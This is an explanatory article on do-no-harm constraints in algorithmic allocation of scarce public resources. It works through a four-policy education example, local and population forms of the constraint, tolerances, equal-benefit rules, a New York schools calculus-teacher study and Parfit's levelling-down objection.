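# Do-no-harm constraints in algorithmic resource allocation

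## Allocating a resource between unequal groups

A do-no-harm constraint is a rule for dividing a scarce resource among groups whose outcomes already differ. It excludes any allocation that is expected to leave one of the groups worse off than at an agreed starting point. Researchers have proposed such rules for algorithms that advise public bodies on spending, such as which schools should get money for an extra teacher. An algorithm can narrow the gap between two groups by raising the outcomes of the group that is behind, lowering those of the group that is ahead, or both. Measuring the remaining gap is not enough to tell which of these happened. Whether the algorithm should be allowed to lower any group's outcomes, and on what terms, is disputed.

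### Policies, budgets and outcomes

Los Angeles County had more than 75,000 people without housing in June 2024 and about 28,600 permanent housing units, many of them already occupied. These figures appear in a later revision of *Learning Optimal and Fair Policies for Online Allocation of Scarce Societal Resources* (2023), in which Tang, Koçyiğit and colleagues study how to assign the units. Many American communities have relied on a questionnaire that scores each person's vulnerability from 0 to 17. People who scored 8 or more had priority for permanent supportive housing, the most intensive form of help. Those who scored 4 to 7 were eligible for a short-term rent subsidy, and those who scored below 4 were eligible only for services.

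A set of cut-offs like this is an allocation policy, which is a rule that uses what an agency knows about a person (or a school, or a district) to determine what that person receives, or the probability of receiving it. The budget limits what a policy may hand out, whether in money, housing units or the number of sites it can serve. Tang and colleagues object that the cut-offs do not account for the budget. Because the cut-offs stay the same however many people and units arrive, more people can qualify than there are units.

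To compare policies, an agency needs to predict each group's expected outcome under each policy. A group is a set of people whose average outcome someone tracks, such as a racial category or an income band. Its expected outcome under a policy is the average result that a causal model predicts for its members if the agency adopts that policy. The prediction has to be causal because the agency needs to know what would happen if it changed who gets help. For example, caseworkers picked last year's supportive housing tenants for a reason, so the people housed under a new policy may fare differently. One widely used method, explained in *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (Bian, Wang and colleagues, 2026), is to fit a model to past data that relates people's results to their characteristics and the help they received, and then to average the model's predictions for the help each person would have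 received under the policy.

Such predictions can be wrong, and their errors carry over into any policy based on them. Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, reviews how economists try to limit this risk. They usually measure it by regret, the average welfare lost by adopting the policy chosen from the data instead of the truly best one. Prediction errors can also undermine constraints. *Fairness under Prediction Error in Predict-then-Optimize Pipelines* (2026) studies a budgeted allocation with a constraint that links the groups' benefits per person. It concludes that the constraint can hold exactly for the predicted outcomes but fail for the real ones, even when the predictor is reasonably accurate.

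Equal shares of a resource do not guarantee equal outcomes. In Los Angeles, agencies gave out housing at equal rates across racial groups, yet Black residents of supportive housing returned to homelessness more often than others. Bian and colleagues call equality in allocation "action fairness" and equality in results "outcome fairness". They observe that a job-training scheme may admit all groups at the same rate, while poor transport or caring for relatives keeps some participants from finishing. In the data on one such programme, they found that one demographic group had a nearly 20 per cent lower probability of securing an internship than another. Do-no-harm constraints protect a group's outcomes, whatever share of the resource it gets.

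The baseline is the situation against which gains and losses are measured, often the outcome with no new intervention. Disparity measures how far apart the groups' expected outcomes are. In *Disaggregated Interventions to Reduce Inequality*, Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2021) use these terms together in a small invented example. An employer recruits at two universities and wants a better gender balance among its applicants. At the baseline, about 8 per cent of one gender group apply and 16 per cent of the other, a disparity of roughly 8 percentage points. The budget covers one booth at one career fair. The causal model predicts that a booth at the first university would leave the disparity at about 8 points, while a booth at the second would cut it to 6, so the employer chooses the second.

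Each university is a local unit that either receives the intervention as a whole or goes without it. Members of both groups study at each one, so the employer cannot send a booth to only one gender. Students may also visit the other university's fair, so a booth at one university can change applications at both. *Fair Policy Learning under Bipartite Network Interference* (2026) describes the same difficulty in environmental policy, where an intervention at one site affects both groups and nobody can treat only the group that is behind. This is one reason a policy designed to help one group can have side effects on another.

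### Gaps in the world and errors in a model

Most research on algorithmic fairness has dealt with a different gap, between a prediction model's results for different groups. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), for example, uses the records of 24,400 domestic and 17,738 international students to test an early-warning system that predicts which students will succeed. Under one of its measures, equal opportunity, the system is fair if it predicts success at the same rate for domestic students who succeed as for international students who succeed.

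A gap of that sort is a fault in the model's output, and a better model can remove it. An allocating agency wants to narrow a gap in the results themselves, which existed before anyone built a model. If an early-warning system predicted every student's result correctly, its error rate would be zero for both groups, but international students might still fail twice as often as domestic ones. Bynum and colleagues insist on this distinction and call the task of narrowing an existing gap "impact remediation".

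Hounzinhin, Ratnani and El Akri (2026) argue in *Hiding a Gap Does Not Close It* that predicting what a student needs and deciding how much help to give are different tasks. Confusing the two can do damage. They examined a popular method for reducing bias, which removes information about group membership from the model behind an automated tutor. On three real data sets, the altered model predicted almost no gap between groups when there was one. A tutor that offers help to students with a low predicted chance of success would then offer less help to the group that is behind.

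Prediction and allocation still overlap, because most allocation algorithms contain a prediction. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* (2026) treats risk prediction and resource allocation as two considerations within one decision. It warns that when the resource is very limited and the predictions are uncertain, worse predictions for one population can lead to a large difference in what that population receives. Prediction errors therefore matter to an allocating agency because of their effect on people's outcomes.

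### Four policies for two groups

Suppose an education authority is responsible for two equally sized groups of students. In group A, 40 per cent pass the final examination, compared with 60 per cent in group B. The authority must choose one of four policies, all within its budget, and adopt it in full.

Policy W puts better-trained teachers into every school. Both groups improve, but B improves more than A. Policy X pays for evening tutoring for group A only. Policy Y withdraws an advanced course that mostly B students take, without replacing it. Policy Z moves experienced teachers from the schools most B students attend to the schools most A students attend.

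| Policy | Pass rate, A | Pass rate, B | Gap | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 40 | 60 | 20 | 50 |
| W | 45 | 68 | 23 | 56.5 |
| X | 44 | 60 | 16 | 52 |
| Y | 40 | 54 | 14 | 47 |
| Z | 48 | 55 | 7 | 51.5 |

Everyone gains under W, but the gap widens from 20 points to 23. In the simulations in *Fair Policy Learning under Bipartite Network Interference*, the policy that maximised total welfare also widened the gap, because one group benefited much more from the intervention than the other. The policy that limited disparity produced a narrower gap but a smaller total gain. An authority that cared only about the average pass rate would choose W and accept the 23-point gap.

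An algorithm instructed only to minimize the gap picks Z, which has a gap of 7. If Z is ruled out, for example because the teachers' contracts forbid the moves, the algorithm picks Y. Y does nothing for A, lowers B by six points and leaves the population as a whole worse off than before. Its only advantage over X, which would have helped A without harming B, is that the gap is two points narrower.

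A do-no-harm constraint changes the choice. If the baseline is the pass rates before the intervention, the constraint rules out Y and Z because each lowers B's pass rate below 60. Of the remaining options, W and X, X has the smaller gap, so the algorithm picks X whether or not Z is available.

Another rule compares the policies with each other instead of with the baseline. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) defines a policy as Pareto-dominated if some feasible alternative is at least as good on every measure of utility considered and better on at least one. A feasible policy with no such alternative is Pareto-efficient. Here the measures are the two groups' pass rates. W dominates X and Y because both A and B do better under W. Nothing dominates W or Z, and Z is the best of the four for A. The efficient policies are therefore W and Z, and an algorithm that picks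 the efficient policy with the smallest gap picks Z. If Z is unavailable, W is the only efficient policy left, so the algorithm picks it even though the gap is wider than at the start.

The rules differ most when Z is not an option. Minimising the gap alone gives Y, minimising it under a do-no-harm constraint gives X, and minimising it among efficient policies gives W.

### Levelling down and transfers

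Y and Z both lower group B, so a do-no-harm constraint forbids both, but only under Z does anyone gain from B's loss. Imagining each policy undone shows the difference. If the authority restores the advanced course that Y abolished, B returns to 60 and A stays at 40. If it reverses Z and sends the teachers back, B recovers and A falls from 48 to 40. Y is a case of levelling down, which means narrowing a gap by lowering the better-off group when nobody gains. Z is a transfer, in which one group loses because the resource goes to another group that gains. X is levelling up, because it raises A and leaves B where it was.

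Criticism of levelling down in algorithms comes mainly from research on prediction models. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) point out in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that a model can meet a requirement for equal performance by performing worse for the group it served best. They are concerned with cases where the decline does not cause any improvement for the other group, as when a cancer-screening model misses more cancers in one group merely so that the groups' detection rates match.

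Two examples in *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023), by Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, show why scarcity matters. The first is screening for diabetes, which the United States could afford to offer to every adult. By the estimates the paper uses, a patient typically benefits from screening if their risk of diabetes exceeds 1.5 per cent. To miss the same proportion of diabetics among White and Asian patients, a clinic would have to screen White patients from a risk of 0.9 per cent and Asian patients only from 2.5 per cent. Some White patients would then undergo a test whose drawbacks outweigh its benefits for them, and some Asian patients would go without a test they need, while neither mistake would help anyone in the other group.

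In the second example, a city has $10,000 for rides to court, at $5 a mile, and 10,000 residents with court dates, half of them Black and half White. The Black residents live farther from the courthouse on average, so their rides cost more. Spending the money to maximize additional court appearances yields 730, with about 30 per cent of the rides going to Black residents. Requiring that half the rides go to Black residents lowers the total to 710. Because the budget is fixed, funding more rides for one group leaves less money for the other and can reduce its appearances.

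Hounzinhin and colleagues define levelling down more broadly, as any change of policy that narrows the gap while lowering the average of at least one group. Their definition covers Z as well as Y, so it can hide a gain to the other group. In their simulation of an automated tutor, a controller that aimed to narrow the gap in knowledge did so by 0.10 to 0.18 on the simulation's scale, but lowered the leading group's knowledge by 0.05 to 0.09, which they call levelling down. Because the gap shrank by more than the leading group lost, the other group must have gained, so the loss may well have been a transfer in the sense used above. When they added floors under each group's knowledge, which work much as a do-no-harm constraint does, the gap narrowed about as much and neither group lost, but the tutor gave 9 to 14 per cent more help. The loss was therefore avoidable where that extra help is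 available. Otherwise, someone has to decide whether to accept the transfer.

### No harm and Pareto efficiency

Harming no group and being Pareto-efficient are different properties, as the example shows. X harms no group, since neither falls below the baseline, but it is worse for both groups than W. Z is efficient, since no alternative helps one group without hurting the other, but B loses five points under it. A do-no-harm constraint compares a policy with a fixed baseline, either in the past or in a hypothetical present, while efficiency compares it with everything else the authority could do with the same budget.

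*Fair Policy Targeting* (Viviano and Bradic, 2020) proposes selecting the fairest of the Pareto-efficient policies. It presents this rule under the motto "first do no harm", which is confusing because "harm" here means waste. In the paper's illustration, a programme can treat at most a certain share of the population, and unfairness is the difference between what the two groups gain from treatment. Treating nobody then gets a perfect fairness score, because both groups gain nothing. The efficiency requirement excludes this policy by forcing the programme to use its whole capacity. It does not stop one group from ending up below the baseline, as Z does.

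Their illustration measures disparity by the difference between the groups' gains, while the table above uses the difference between the groups' levels. Switching from levels to gains reverses the ranking of the four policies. The disparity in gains is 3 for W (8 points against 5), 4 for X, 6 for Y and 13 for Z, so their rule would choose W even with Z available. For an authority that wants to close an existing gap, the difference in levels is the natural measure, because equal gains leave the gap unchanged.

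Other methods put fairness first. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025) describes a method that looks for the policy with the best total outcome under a fairness constraint, even if that policy makes one group worse off. The method guarantees neither efficiency nor the absence of harm.

X is inefficient partly because the list of options is short. Suppose the authority could run Z for 60 per cent of each group and W for the rest, with the same effects as before. Group A would average 46.8 and group B 60.2, a gap of 13.4. Both groups would do better than under X, the gap would be narrower, and neither group would fall below the baseline. However, the group B students under Z would still average 55, and a constraint on the group's average does not protect them.

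In practice, a do-no-harm constraint may also make an allocation more efficient. Bynum and colleagues applied their method to 490 public schools in New York City, supposing that 100 of them could receive funding for a calculus teacher. The outcome was the share of students who take a college entrance examination, and disparity was the sum of the differences between all pairs of seven racial and ethnic groups. The plan that minimised disparity reduced it from 1.429 to 1.386, but the predicted rate for students of two or more races fell by 1.35 per cent. The best plan under a do-no-harm constraint reduced disparity only to 1.394, but all seven groups did better under it than under the first plan, so the loss in the first plan gave the other groups no advantage.

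They also computed a plan that maximised the total number of examination-takers. Like policy W, it raised the rate for every group and widened the gap, to 1.435. Neither this plan nor the constrained one was better for every group. The rate for Black students rose more under the constraint (1.78 per cent against 1.21), while the rate for White students rose more under the plan that maximised the total (1.48 per cent against 0.74).

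## How a do-no-harm constraint is written

A do-no-harm constraint is a short inequality. To write one, an agency must first define the groups, identify where the resource can go, estimate what will happen if it goes there, and decide how many people to average the result over. Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich go through these choices one by one in the paper that contains the career-fair example. Several other rules differ from theirs in a single term, which sometimes has a large effect on who may be made worse off.

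### Units, groups and spillovers

Their formulation sorts one population both into local units, such as the two universities, numbered i = 1 to m, and into groups, numbered k = 1 to r. The groups cut across the units, so each combination of a unit and a group forms a cell, such as group A at the first university. The cell for unit i and group k contains nᵢₖ people, and group k has nₖ people across all units.

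A plan, z, is a list of m zeros and ones, with a one for each unit that receives the intervention. Yᵢₖ(z) is the outcome, usually a rate, in a cell under that plan, and E[Yᵢₖ(z)] is the value a causal model predicts for it. The baseline, E[Yᵢₖ], is the predicted value with no new intervention.

The outcome in unit i depends on the whole plan, not only on what unit i receives, so the notation allows for interference, where an intervention in one unit affects outcomes in another. In the career-fair example, a booth at the second university raises the application rate at the *first* university from 10 to 15 per cent for group A and from 20 to 25 per cent for group B, because students may visit either fair. An agency that assessed each university separately would miss these gains, as well as any losses that arose in the same way.

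In some problems, the people affected by an intervention do not live in the places that receive it. *Fair Policy Learning under Bipartite Network Interference* concerns scrubbers, devices that remove sulphur dioxide from the exhaust of coal-fired power plants. There are 459 plants and 35,036 postal areas, and each area's exposure to the policy is a sum over all the plants with scrubbers, weighted by how much of each plant's pollution the wind carries there. Because people live in the postal areas, an agency that wanted to protect each group in each place would have to write its constraint for those areas. Spillovers can also make groups' interests conflict. In the paper's simulated data, a scrubber benefits one group at 99.6 per cent of the plants and the other group at 3.9 per cent, so a rule that no group may lose would permit few installations. The paper's own rule requires Pareto efficiency,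 which does not guarantee either group a minimum outcome.

Bynum and colleagues treat a group only as a set of people. Many causal methods in fairness research estimate how a person's outcome would differ if the person's race were different, and researchers have long disputed whether that question makes sense. Bynum and colleagues avoid it by modeling how a booth or a teacher would change each group's average outcome. A do-no-harm constraint needs no other causal information. The agency must still choose the groups, and that choice affects the result, as the New York schools study below illustrates.

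### The objective and the budget

Group k's expected outcome across the population is the average of its cells, weighted by their size:

μₖ(z) = (1/nₖ) Σᵢ nᵢₖ E[Yᵢₖ(z)]

Disparity, δ(z), is the sum of the absolute differences |μₖ(z) − μₗ(z)| over all pairs of groups k and l. The algorithm looks for the plan with the smallest δ(z) among those the agency can afford. If the budget covers b interventions, the constraint is Σᵢ zᵢ ≤ b.

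With two groups, there is only one difference to compute. The first university in the example has 100 students from group A and 150 from group B, and the second has 75 and 100. With a booth at the second university, the model predicts that 15 per cent of group A will apply at either university. For group B, it predicts 25 per cent at the first and 15 per cent at the second, an average of 21 per cent when weighted by enrolment. The gap between the groups is 6 points. With the booth at the first university, the averages are 15.7 per cent for group A and 24 per cent for group B, a gap of 8.3 points. The algorithm chooses the second university because the gap is smaller, although both groups would apply at higher rates if the booth went to the first. A do-no-harm constraint would not change this choice, because neither booth lowers any cell below its baseline and the constraint does not protect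 anyone from missing a larger gain.

Bynum and colleagues also describe an objective that adds up the gaps within each local unit. The two objectives can disagree, because groups may do equally well within every school and still differ across the city if one group is concentrated in schools where few students of any group succeed. An agency that minimised only the gaps within schools would count that city as equal.

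### Two forms of the constraint

The same choice between looking inside each unit and looking across all of them arises for the constraint. In its local form, the constraint applies to each group inside each local unit:

E[Yᵢₖ(z)] − E[Yᵢₖ] ≥ η, for every cell (i, k) in a set G

The left-hand side is the predicted change in one cell. The tolerance, η, is the smallest change the agency will permit there. G is the set of cells the agency has decided to protect, which may be the whole grid or may leave out cells with very few people.

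The population form applies to each group's average over all units:

(1/nₖ) Σᵢ nᵢₖ (E[Yᵢₖ(z)] − E[Yᵢₖ]) ≥ η, for every group k

The population form compares the size-weighted average of the changes in a group's cells with η, so a gain in one unit can offset a loss in another. For a city with 490 schools and seven groups, the population form has seven inequalities and the local form has up to 3,430.

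If every cell meets the local form, the population form holds at the same tolerance, because an average of numbers that are all at least η is also at least η. But the population form can hold even when some cells fail the local form. Suppose two districts, North and South, have equal numbers of people from groups A and B, and in both districts A starts at 40 and B at 60. The authority moves staff from North to South.

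| | A before | A after | B before | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 40 | 36 | 60 | 58 |
| South | 40 | 52 | 60 | 64 |
| Both districts | 40 | 44 | 60 | 61 |

Across the population, group A gains four points and group B gains one, so the gap between them narrows from 20 points to 17. At a tolerance of zero, the move passes the population form of the constraint but fails the local form, because both groups in North lose. The gap within North also widens, from 20 points to 22.

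The plan passes the population form because group A's gains in South offset its losses in North, even though the plan doesn't compensate anyone in North. The result also depends on where people live. If North had more than three times as many members of A as South, A's changes of −4 and +12 would average to a loss, and the plan would fail. It would also fail if North had more than twice as many members of B as South, because B's changes are −2 and +4.

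When the authority cannot hire more teachers, moving a good one out of any district will normally lower some cell there. At zero tolerance, the local form would then forbid nearly every move, however unequal the existing distribution, and the authority could decide only how to allocate new resources. The population form allows moves between districts as long as no group loses overall. Choosing between the two forms partly means deciding whether a district's residents have a claim as residents, or only as members of a group that extends beyond the district.

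Both forms can be written as versions of one rule, as in a recent model of organ allocation. *Dynamic Pooling and Regional Participation in Deceased-Donor Organ Allocation* (Okada, 2026) studies regions deciding whether to merge their waiting lists. Each combination of region and medical type is a class of patients, like a cell in the grid above. One constraint requires that no region's average benefit fall below what the region would get by keeping its own organs. Another guarantees a minimum benefit to one type of patient in one region. Okada writes both as rows of Mu ≥ c, where u lists the expected benefit of every class, each row of M assigns weights to the classes, and c lists the floors. The row for a region's average contains each type's share of that region's patients, and zeros for all other regions. The row for a single class contains a one for that class and zeros elsewhere.

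In the two-district example, u has four entries. The population form for group A puts a weight of one half on A in North and one half on A in South. The local form puts a weight of one on each cell in turn. Okada's regional constraint would put one half on A in North and one half on B in North. The staff move fails that test as well, because North's average falls from 50 to 47. An agency can protect groups, places or both, depending on the weights it chooses. Protecting an average does not protect each part of it, so a region in Okada's model could keep its average while one type of patient there became worse off.

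### The tolerance

A tolerance of zero forbids any predicted loss. A negative tolerance permits a loss up to a limit, so η = −2 allows a group's pass rate to fall by at most two points. A positive tolerance requires every group to gain at least that much. The tolerance determines which of the four policies from the previous section are allowed. The groups' pass rates change by +5 and +8 points under W, +4 and 0 under X, 0 and −6 under Y, and +8 and −5 under Z.

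| Tolerance η (points) | Policies that pass | Smallest gap among them |
|---|---|---|
| −6 or lower | W, X, Y, Z | Z (7) |
| above −6, up to −5 | W, X, Z | Z (7) |
| above −5, up to 0 | W, X | X (16) |
| above 0, up to 5 | W | W (23) |
| above 5 | none | none |

A positive tolerance gives group B stronger protection, but it excludes X, which gives all its benefit to the group that is behind, and leaves only W, which widens the gap beyond its starting point. Requiring every group to share in the gains is likely to have this effect whenever the budget is small. When the tolerance falls to −5, the algorithm switches directly from X to Z. If there are only a few policies to choose from, a small change in η may make no difference or may change the outcome completely.

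If the baseline is the outcome with no new intervention and the tolerance is zero or less, at least one plan is always permitted, because the agency can do nothing. With a positive tolerance, there may be no permitted plan. Okada proves that some positive tolerance is always feasible in the organ model, because a merged waiting list can reproduce what each region did alone and also use organs that would otherwise be wasted for lack of a suitable local patient. The planner can spread the benefit of those extra organs over all the regions. But a merged list can still leave a region's patients worse off. In one example, a region with one donated organ for every two patients joins a region with one for every thirty. If the merged list ranks patients purely by medical value, so many organs leave the first region that its patients do worse on average than before.

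The tolerance is in the units of the outcome, so the same tolerance permits a larger proportional loss for a group that starts from a lower level. A loss of two percentage points is a twentieth of the pass rate for a group at 40 per cent and a thirtieth for a group at 60 per cent. An agency that wanted to limit proportional losses would need a separate tolerance for each group. In the population form, a tolerance of −2 limits the fall in a group's average to two points but does not limit the fall in any one district.

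### Minimum levels and equal gains

A minimum threshold protects people from being badly off, rather than from becoming worse off as a do-no-harm constraint does. Bynum and colleagues write it as μₖ(z) ≥ κ, where κ is one level that every group must reach, such as a pass rate of 45 per cent. A do-no-harm constraint could be written in the same way, but with each group's own baseline plus η as the floor. Under a threshold of 45, policies W and Z pass, and an algorithm that minimises the gap picks Z, under which group B loses five points. Policy X fails because it raises group A only to 44, although nobody loses under it. Some critics of levelling down favour such minimum rates as a remedy.

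*Pragmatic Fairness* (Gultchin, Guo and colleagues, 2023) proposes an "equal benefit" constraint that also starts from a baseline, in this case the policy in force when the agency collected its data. A person's gain is their outcome under the new policy minus their outcome under the old one, and the constraint requires gains to have the same distribution in every group. If a tenth of group A gains more than five points, so must a tenth of group B. The algorithm chooses the policy with the best average outcome among those that meet this condition.

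They recommend the rule for two kinds of situation. In the first, part of the existing disparity is legitimate, as when a new tax system should preserve the favourable treatment of working mothers. In the second, an agency can do little about a gap but wants at least to avoid widening it. Their example is the redesign of a health app, which younger users will probably take to more readily than older ones.

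The rule keeps existing gaps because adding the same gain to both groups does not change the difference between them. If A and B each gain five points, they move from 40 and 60 to 45 and 65, and the gap is still 20. Equal losses also leave the gap unchanged, so a policy that lowered everyone by five points would satisfy the constraint. An algorithm that maximises the average would avoid such a policy if it could keep the old one, but the constraint itself allows it. None of the four policies W to Z meets the equal benefit condition, because the two groups' average gains differ under each policy.

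Equal benefit is also much harder to verify than the absence of a group loss. A do-no-harm constraint uses only averages, and the average gain is the difference between two averages, which an agency can estimate from different people. The distribution of gains depends on how each person would fare under both policies, and no one can be observed under both. Gultchin and colleagues therefore assume that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, the two outcomes follow a joint normal distribution with an unknown correlation. If outcomes under each policy have a standard deviation of 10 and the average gain is 2, a correlation of 1 means that everyone gains exactly 2. With a correlation of −1, the gains have a standard deviation of 20, and about 46 per cent of people lose. Because the correlation cannot be determined from the data, the method computes the lowest and highest distributions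 of gains that the assumption allows and requires these bounds to match across groups, although the groups' actual gains may still differ.

Gultchin and colleagues tested the rule on an older set of data about New York schools, using funding levels and outcomes they generated themselves. The new policy had a better expected outcome than the old one, and tightening or loosening the equal benefit constraint hardly changed the result for either group of schools. Their alternative, "moderation breaking", limits the part of the disparity that arises because the same action works better for one group than for another. When they made this limit strict on the same data, by contrast, the algorithm moved more majority-White schools to lower funding levels and gave the others as much as the permitted range allowed. This is closer to minimising disparity, and it too has no floor for the group that is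 ahead.

"Benefit fairness" has a similar name but concerns who gets the treatment. As Plecko and Bareinboim (2023) define it in *Causal Fairness for Outcome Control*, it requires that people with the same expected benefit have the same chance of treatment, whichever group they belong to. In their invented example, surgery helps cancer patients more the more severe their illness is, and men tend to be more severely ill. A clinic that operates on everyone above a fixed severity satisfies benefit fairness, but it treats 75 per cent of the men and 25 per cent of the women. By the example's equations, the average chance of surviving two years rises by about 19 percentage points for men and 6 for women. Since both groups gain, a do-no-harm constraint would permit the policy if the baseline were no surgery, but an equal benefit constraint would rule it out because the gains are unequal.

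The guarantee can also be built into the objective. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) does this for prediction models by comparing each model with a baseline and choosing the one whose smallest relative improvement across all groups is largest. The baseline's own improvement is zero for every group, so if it is among the options, the chosen model's smallest improvement cannot be below zero and no group ends up worse off. An allocating agency that used this approach would not have to choose a tolerance, but it would have to give up minimising disparity as its aim. Among the four policies, W has the largest minimum gain in points, and it widens the gap.

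A policy can satisfy all these rules while some members of a group end up worse off. Limiting harm to individuals requires a separate constraint, which has its own difficulties. For example, *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) caps the probability that a person does worse than under the status quo.

### The New York schools study

Bynum and colleagues used the population form, with a tolerance of zero, in a hypothetical decision about which 100 of the 490 New York schools should get a calculus teacher. They used real school data from 2017–18 and treated the share of students who take the SAT or ACT, the two main American college entrance exams, as a rough indicator of access to higher education.

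Their causal model predicts a separate rate for each group at each school. The prediction depends on the number of full-time counsellors and on whether calculus and other advanced courses are available at that school or one of the five nearest, with nearer courses counting for more. Each effect can vary with the group and with the school's racial make-up. They fitted the model by least squares and then searched for the plan with the smallest disparity, first without a do-no-harm constraint and then with one.

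For comparison, they ran a 2019 method by Matt Kusner and colleagues that maximises total benefit. The table lists the groups by their recorded rates. The other figures for each group are percentage changes from the rate the model predicts with no new teachers, so +1.78 for Black students is a rise of less than half a percentage point.

| Group | Recorded rate, % | Disparity minimised | Disparity minimised, no harm | Total maximised |
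|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic or Latino | 24.3 | +0.24 | +0.54 | +0.72 |
| Black or African American | 24.9 | +1.76 | +1.78 | +1.21 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 25.8 | +5.26 | +5.56 | +3.51 |
| Two or more races | 29.7 | −1.35 | 0.0 | +0.47 |
| White | 32.9 | +0.42 | +0.74 | +1.48 |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 35.5 | +0.16 | +1.02 | +1.64 |
| Asian | 40.0 | +0.10 | +0.11 | +0.63 |
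| All students | | +0.657 | +0.848 | +0.971 |
| Disparity (1.429 at the start) | | 1.386 | 1.394 | 1.435 |

The disparity figures add up the gaps between every pair of groups. Seven groups form 21 pairs, so a disparity of 1.429 means that two groups differ by 6.8 percentage points on average. Minimising disparity alone reduced this average to 6.6 points. It was 6.64 points with the do-no-harm constraint and 6.83 under the plan that maximised the total. On this model, a hundred calculus teachers would do little to narrow the gaps between groups, whichever schools received them.

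Within that narrow range, disparity fell by 0.043 without the constraint and by 0.035 with it, so the constrained plan kept about four fifths of the reduction. The constraint also raised the gain for all students together from 0.657 to 0.848 per cent, which is 87 per cent of the gain under the plan that maximised the total.

Adding the constraint increased the total benefit because the algorithm was minimising disparity, δ(z), rather than maximising the total. Without the constraint, it could give up any amount of benefit for a slightly smaller δ(z), and the constraint happened to exclude a plan that did so. Disparity was higher with the constraint than without, which is consistent with the rule that a restriction can never improve the quantity an algorithm is optimising.

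δ(z) adds up the differences between groups, which explains where the benefit went. A one-point rise for the lowest of seven groups brings it closer to the six others and reduces the sum by six points. The same rise reduces the sum by a net four points for the second-lowest group and two for the third-lowest. It leaves the sum unchanged for the middle group, which moves closer to three groups and further from three. Rises for the top three groups increase the sum by two, four and six points. Applying these weights to the recorded rates and the percentage changes in the table gives results close to the study's own: a change in disparity of about −0.041 for the unconstrained plan, −0.032 for the constrained one and +0.007 for the plan that maximised the total.

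Students of two or more races are the middle group, so their loss of 1.35 per cent did not reduce disparity, and the objective did not penalize it. The loss was a by-product of picking schools for other reasons. To bring their average back to the baseline, the algorithm had to pick some different schools, and calculus teachers at those schools also helped other groups. Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander students, for example, gained 1.02 per cent instead of 0.16. Because they are the second-highest group, their gain accounts for most of the disparity that the constraint added.

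This result depends on the measure of disparity and on the middle position of the group that lost. If the unconstrained plan had lowered the rate for Asian students, the highest group, the loss would have reduced δ(z) at the maximum rate, and forbidding it could have given up much more of the reduction in disparity. The study shows, in one case, that a do-no-harm constraint can give up little of that reduction, which is no reason to expect the same elsewhere.

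No plan took a teacher, a course or any money away from a school. In the model, a new teacher can only make calculus more available, so a group's predicted rate can fall only if the fitted effect of a calculus course on that group is negative at some schools. A real mechanism may explain this, but the study does not identify one, and a model with many coefficients can easily produce a wrong sign for a small group. Bynum and colleagues deliberately did not force the effects to be positive, reasoning that a well-meant intervention may do harm and the model should not hide it. They also caution that the results are sensitive to the choice of model and leave a full check to later work. The extent to which sampling error can produce such a loss is a separate question.

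The study used the population form, so the zero for students of two or more races is their average across the city. The fitted effects are negative at some schools, so the constrained plan may well lower these students' rate there and raise it at others to compensate, as happens to groups A and B in the two-district example. The study did not run the local form.

The zero also means that Bynum and colleagues' constrained plan would have failed if they had set the tolerance to require even a small gain for every group. The plan that maximised the total gain would have passed, since every group gained at least 0.47 per cent, even though it left the groups further apart. Kusner and colleagues' method can also cap "counterfactual privilege", the extra benefit a school receives compared with what the model predicts it would receive if its racial make-up were different. The strictest feasible cap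 reduced the total gain slightly, to 0.953 per cent, and left disparity at 1.435.

Finally, Bynum and colleagues divided each of the seven racial categories by gender, which was recorded in two categories, and minimised disparity among the resulting 14 groups. The budget and the available schools were the same, but the algorithm chose a considerably different set of 100 schools. Among the schools that appeared in only one of the two plans, those in the 14-group plan had a larger share of female students and a noticeably different share of Black students.

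Finer groups would make a do-no-harm constraint stricter, for the same reason that the local form is stricter than the population form. With seven groups, a gain for Black boys can offset a loss for Black girls. Splitting each group by sex gives 14 groups, each with its own inequality, and any plan that satisfies all 14 at zero tolerance also satisfies the original seven. An agency could make the constraint stricter still by splitting groups by income or disability, or by using the local form, which would have up to 6,860 cells for 14 groups and 490 schools. Many cells would contain only a few students, so the model's predictions for them would be weak.

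## The view that no group may be made worse off

The simplest position on losses is that an agency may narrow a gap only by raising the group that is behind. Of the education authority's four policies, this position allows W and X. It forbids Y, which withdraws an advanced course from group B, and Z, which moves B's experienced teachers to group A's schools. The best-known argument for this position concerns levelling down, and philosophers have debated it for decades. That argument is strong against Y but gives no reason to reject Z, so anyone who wants to forbid both needs a further argument about the difference between harming people and failing to help them.

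### The levelling-down objection

The philosopher Derek Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, gave the objection its name. His target is the belief that inequality is bad in itself, apart from any envy, conflict or loss of self-respect that it causes. The objection has three premises and a conclusion:

1. If inequality is bad in itself, any change that reduces it makes things better in at least one respect, however the change comes about.
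2. Some changes reduce inequality by making the better-off worse off, and they benefit nobody.
3. A change that benefits nobody does not make things better in any respect.
4. Therefore, inequality is not bad in itself.

Premise 3 is the person-affecting premise, which ties the value of an outcome to its effects on particular people. Parfit illustrates the objection with a world where some people can see and others cannot. Someone who thinks that all inequality is bad in itself must agree that blinding the sighted would make that world better in one way, even though it would not help the blind.

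Policy Y is a milder case. It lowers B's pass rate by six points and leaves A's where it was. If the authority counted the narrower gap as a benefit, it would have to say who received it, and no student in A passes an examination because B's course closed. The B students who now fail would bear a real loss for the sake of a statistic. (This assumes that the pass rate captures everything that matters to A. If both groups compete for a fixed number of university places, B's fall might help A, and Y would no longer be levelling down.)

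Parfit points out that the levelling-down objection has to be that Y achieves nothing of value, not just that choosing Y would be wrong. Most people who value equality also value welfare, so they can already reject Y because it does more harm than good. If a narrower gap always has some value, an agency can give it a weight in its algorithm's objective, and with a large enough weight the algorithm may choose Y. If the objection is right, a narrower gap should count only when the group that is behind gains.

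Some egalitarians, whom Parfit calls Moderates, hold that when greater inequality is worse for nobody, the benefits to the better-off always outweigh it, so they would never choose to level down. Parfit (2012) denied that this answers the levelling-down objection, because a moral theory can be mistaken about which facts make an outcome better even if its overall verdicts are right. But an agency needs only the verdict, so it can rule out levelling down on the Moderates' grounds without accepting the person-affecting premise.

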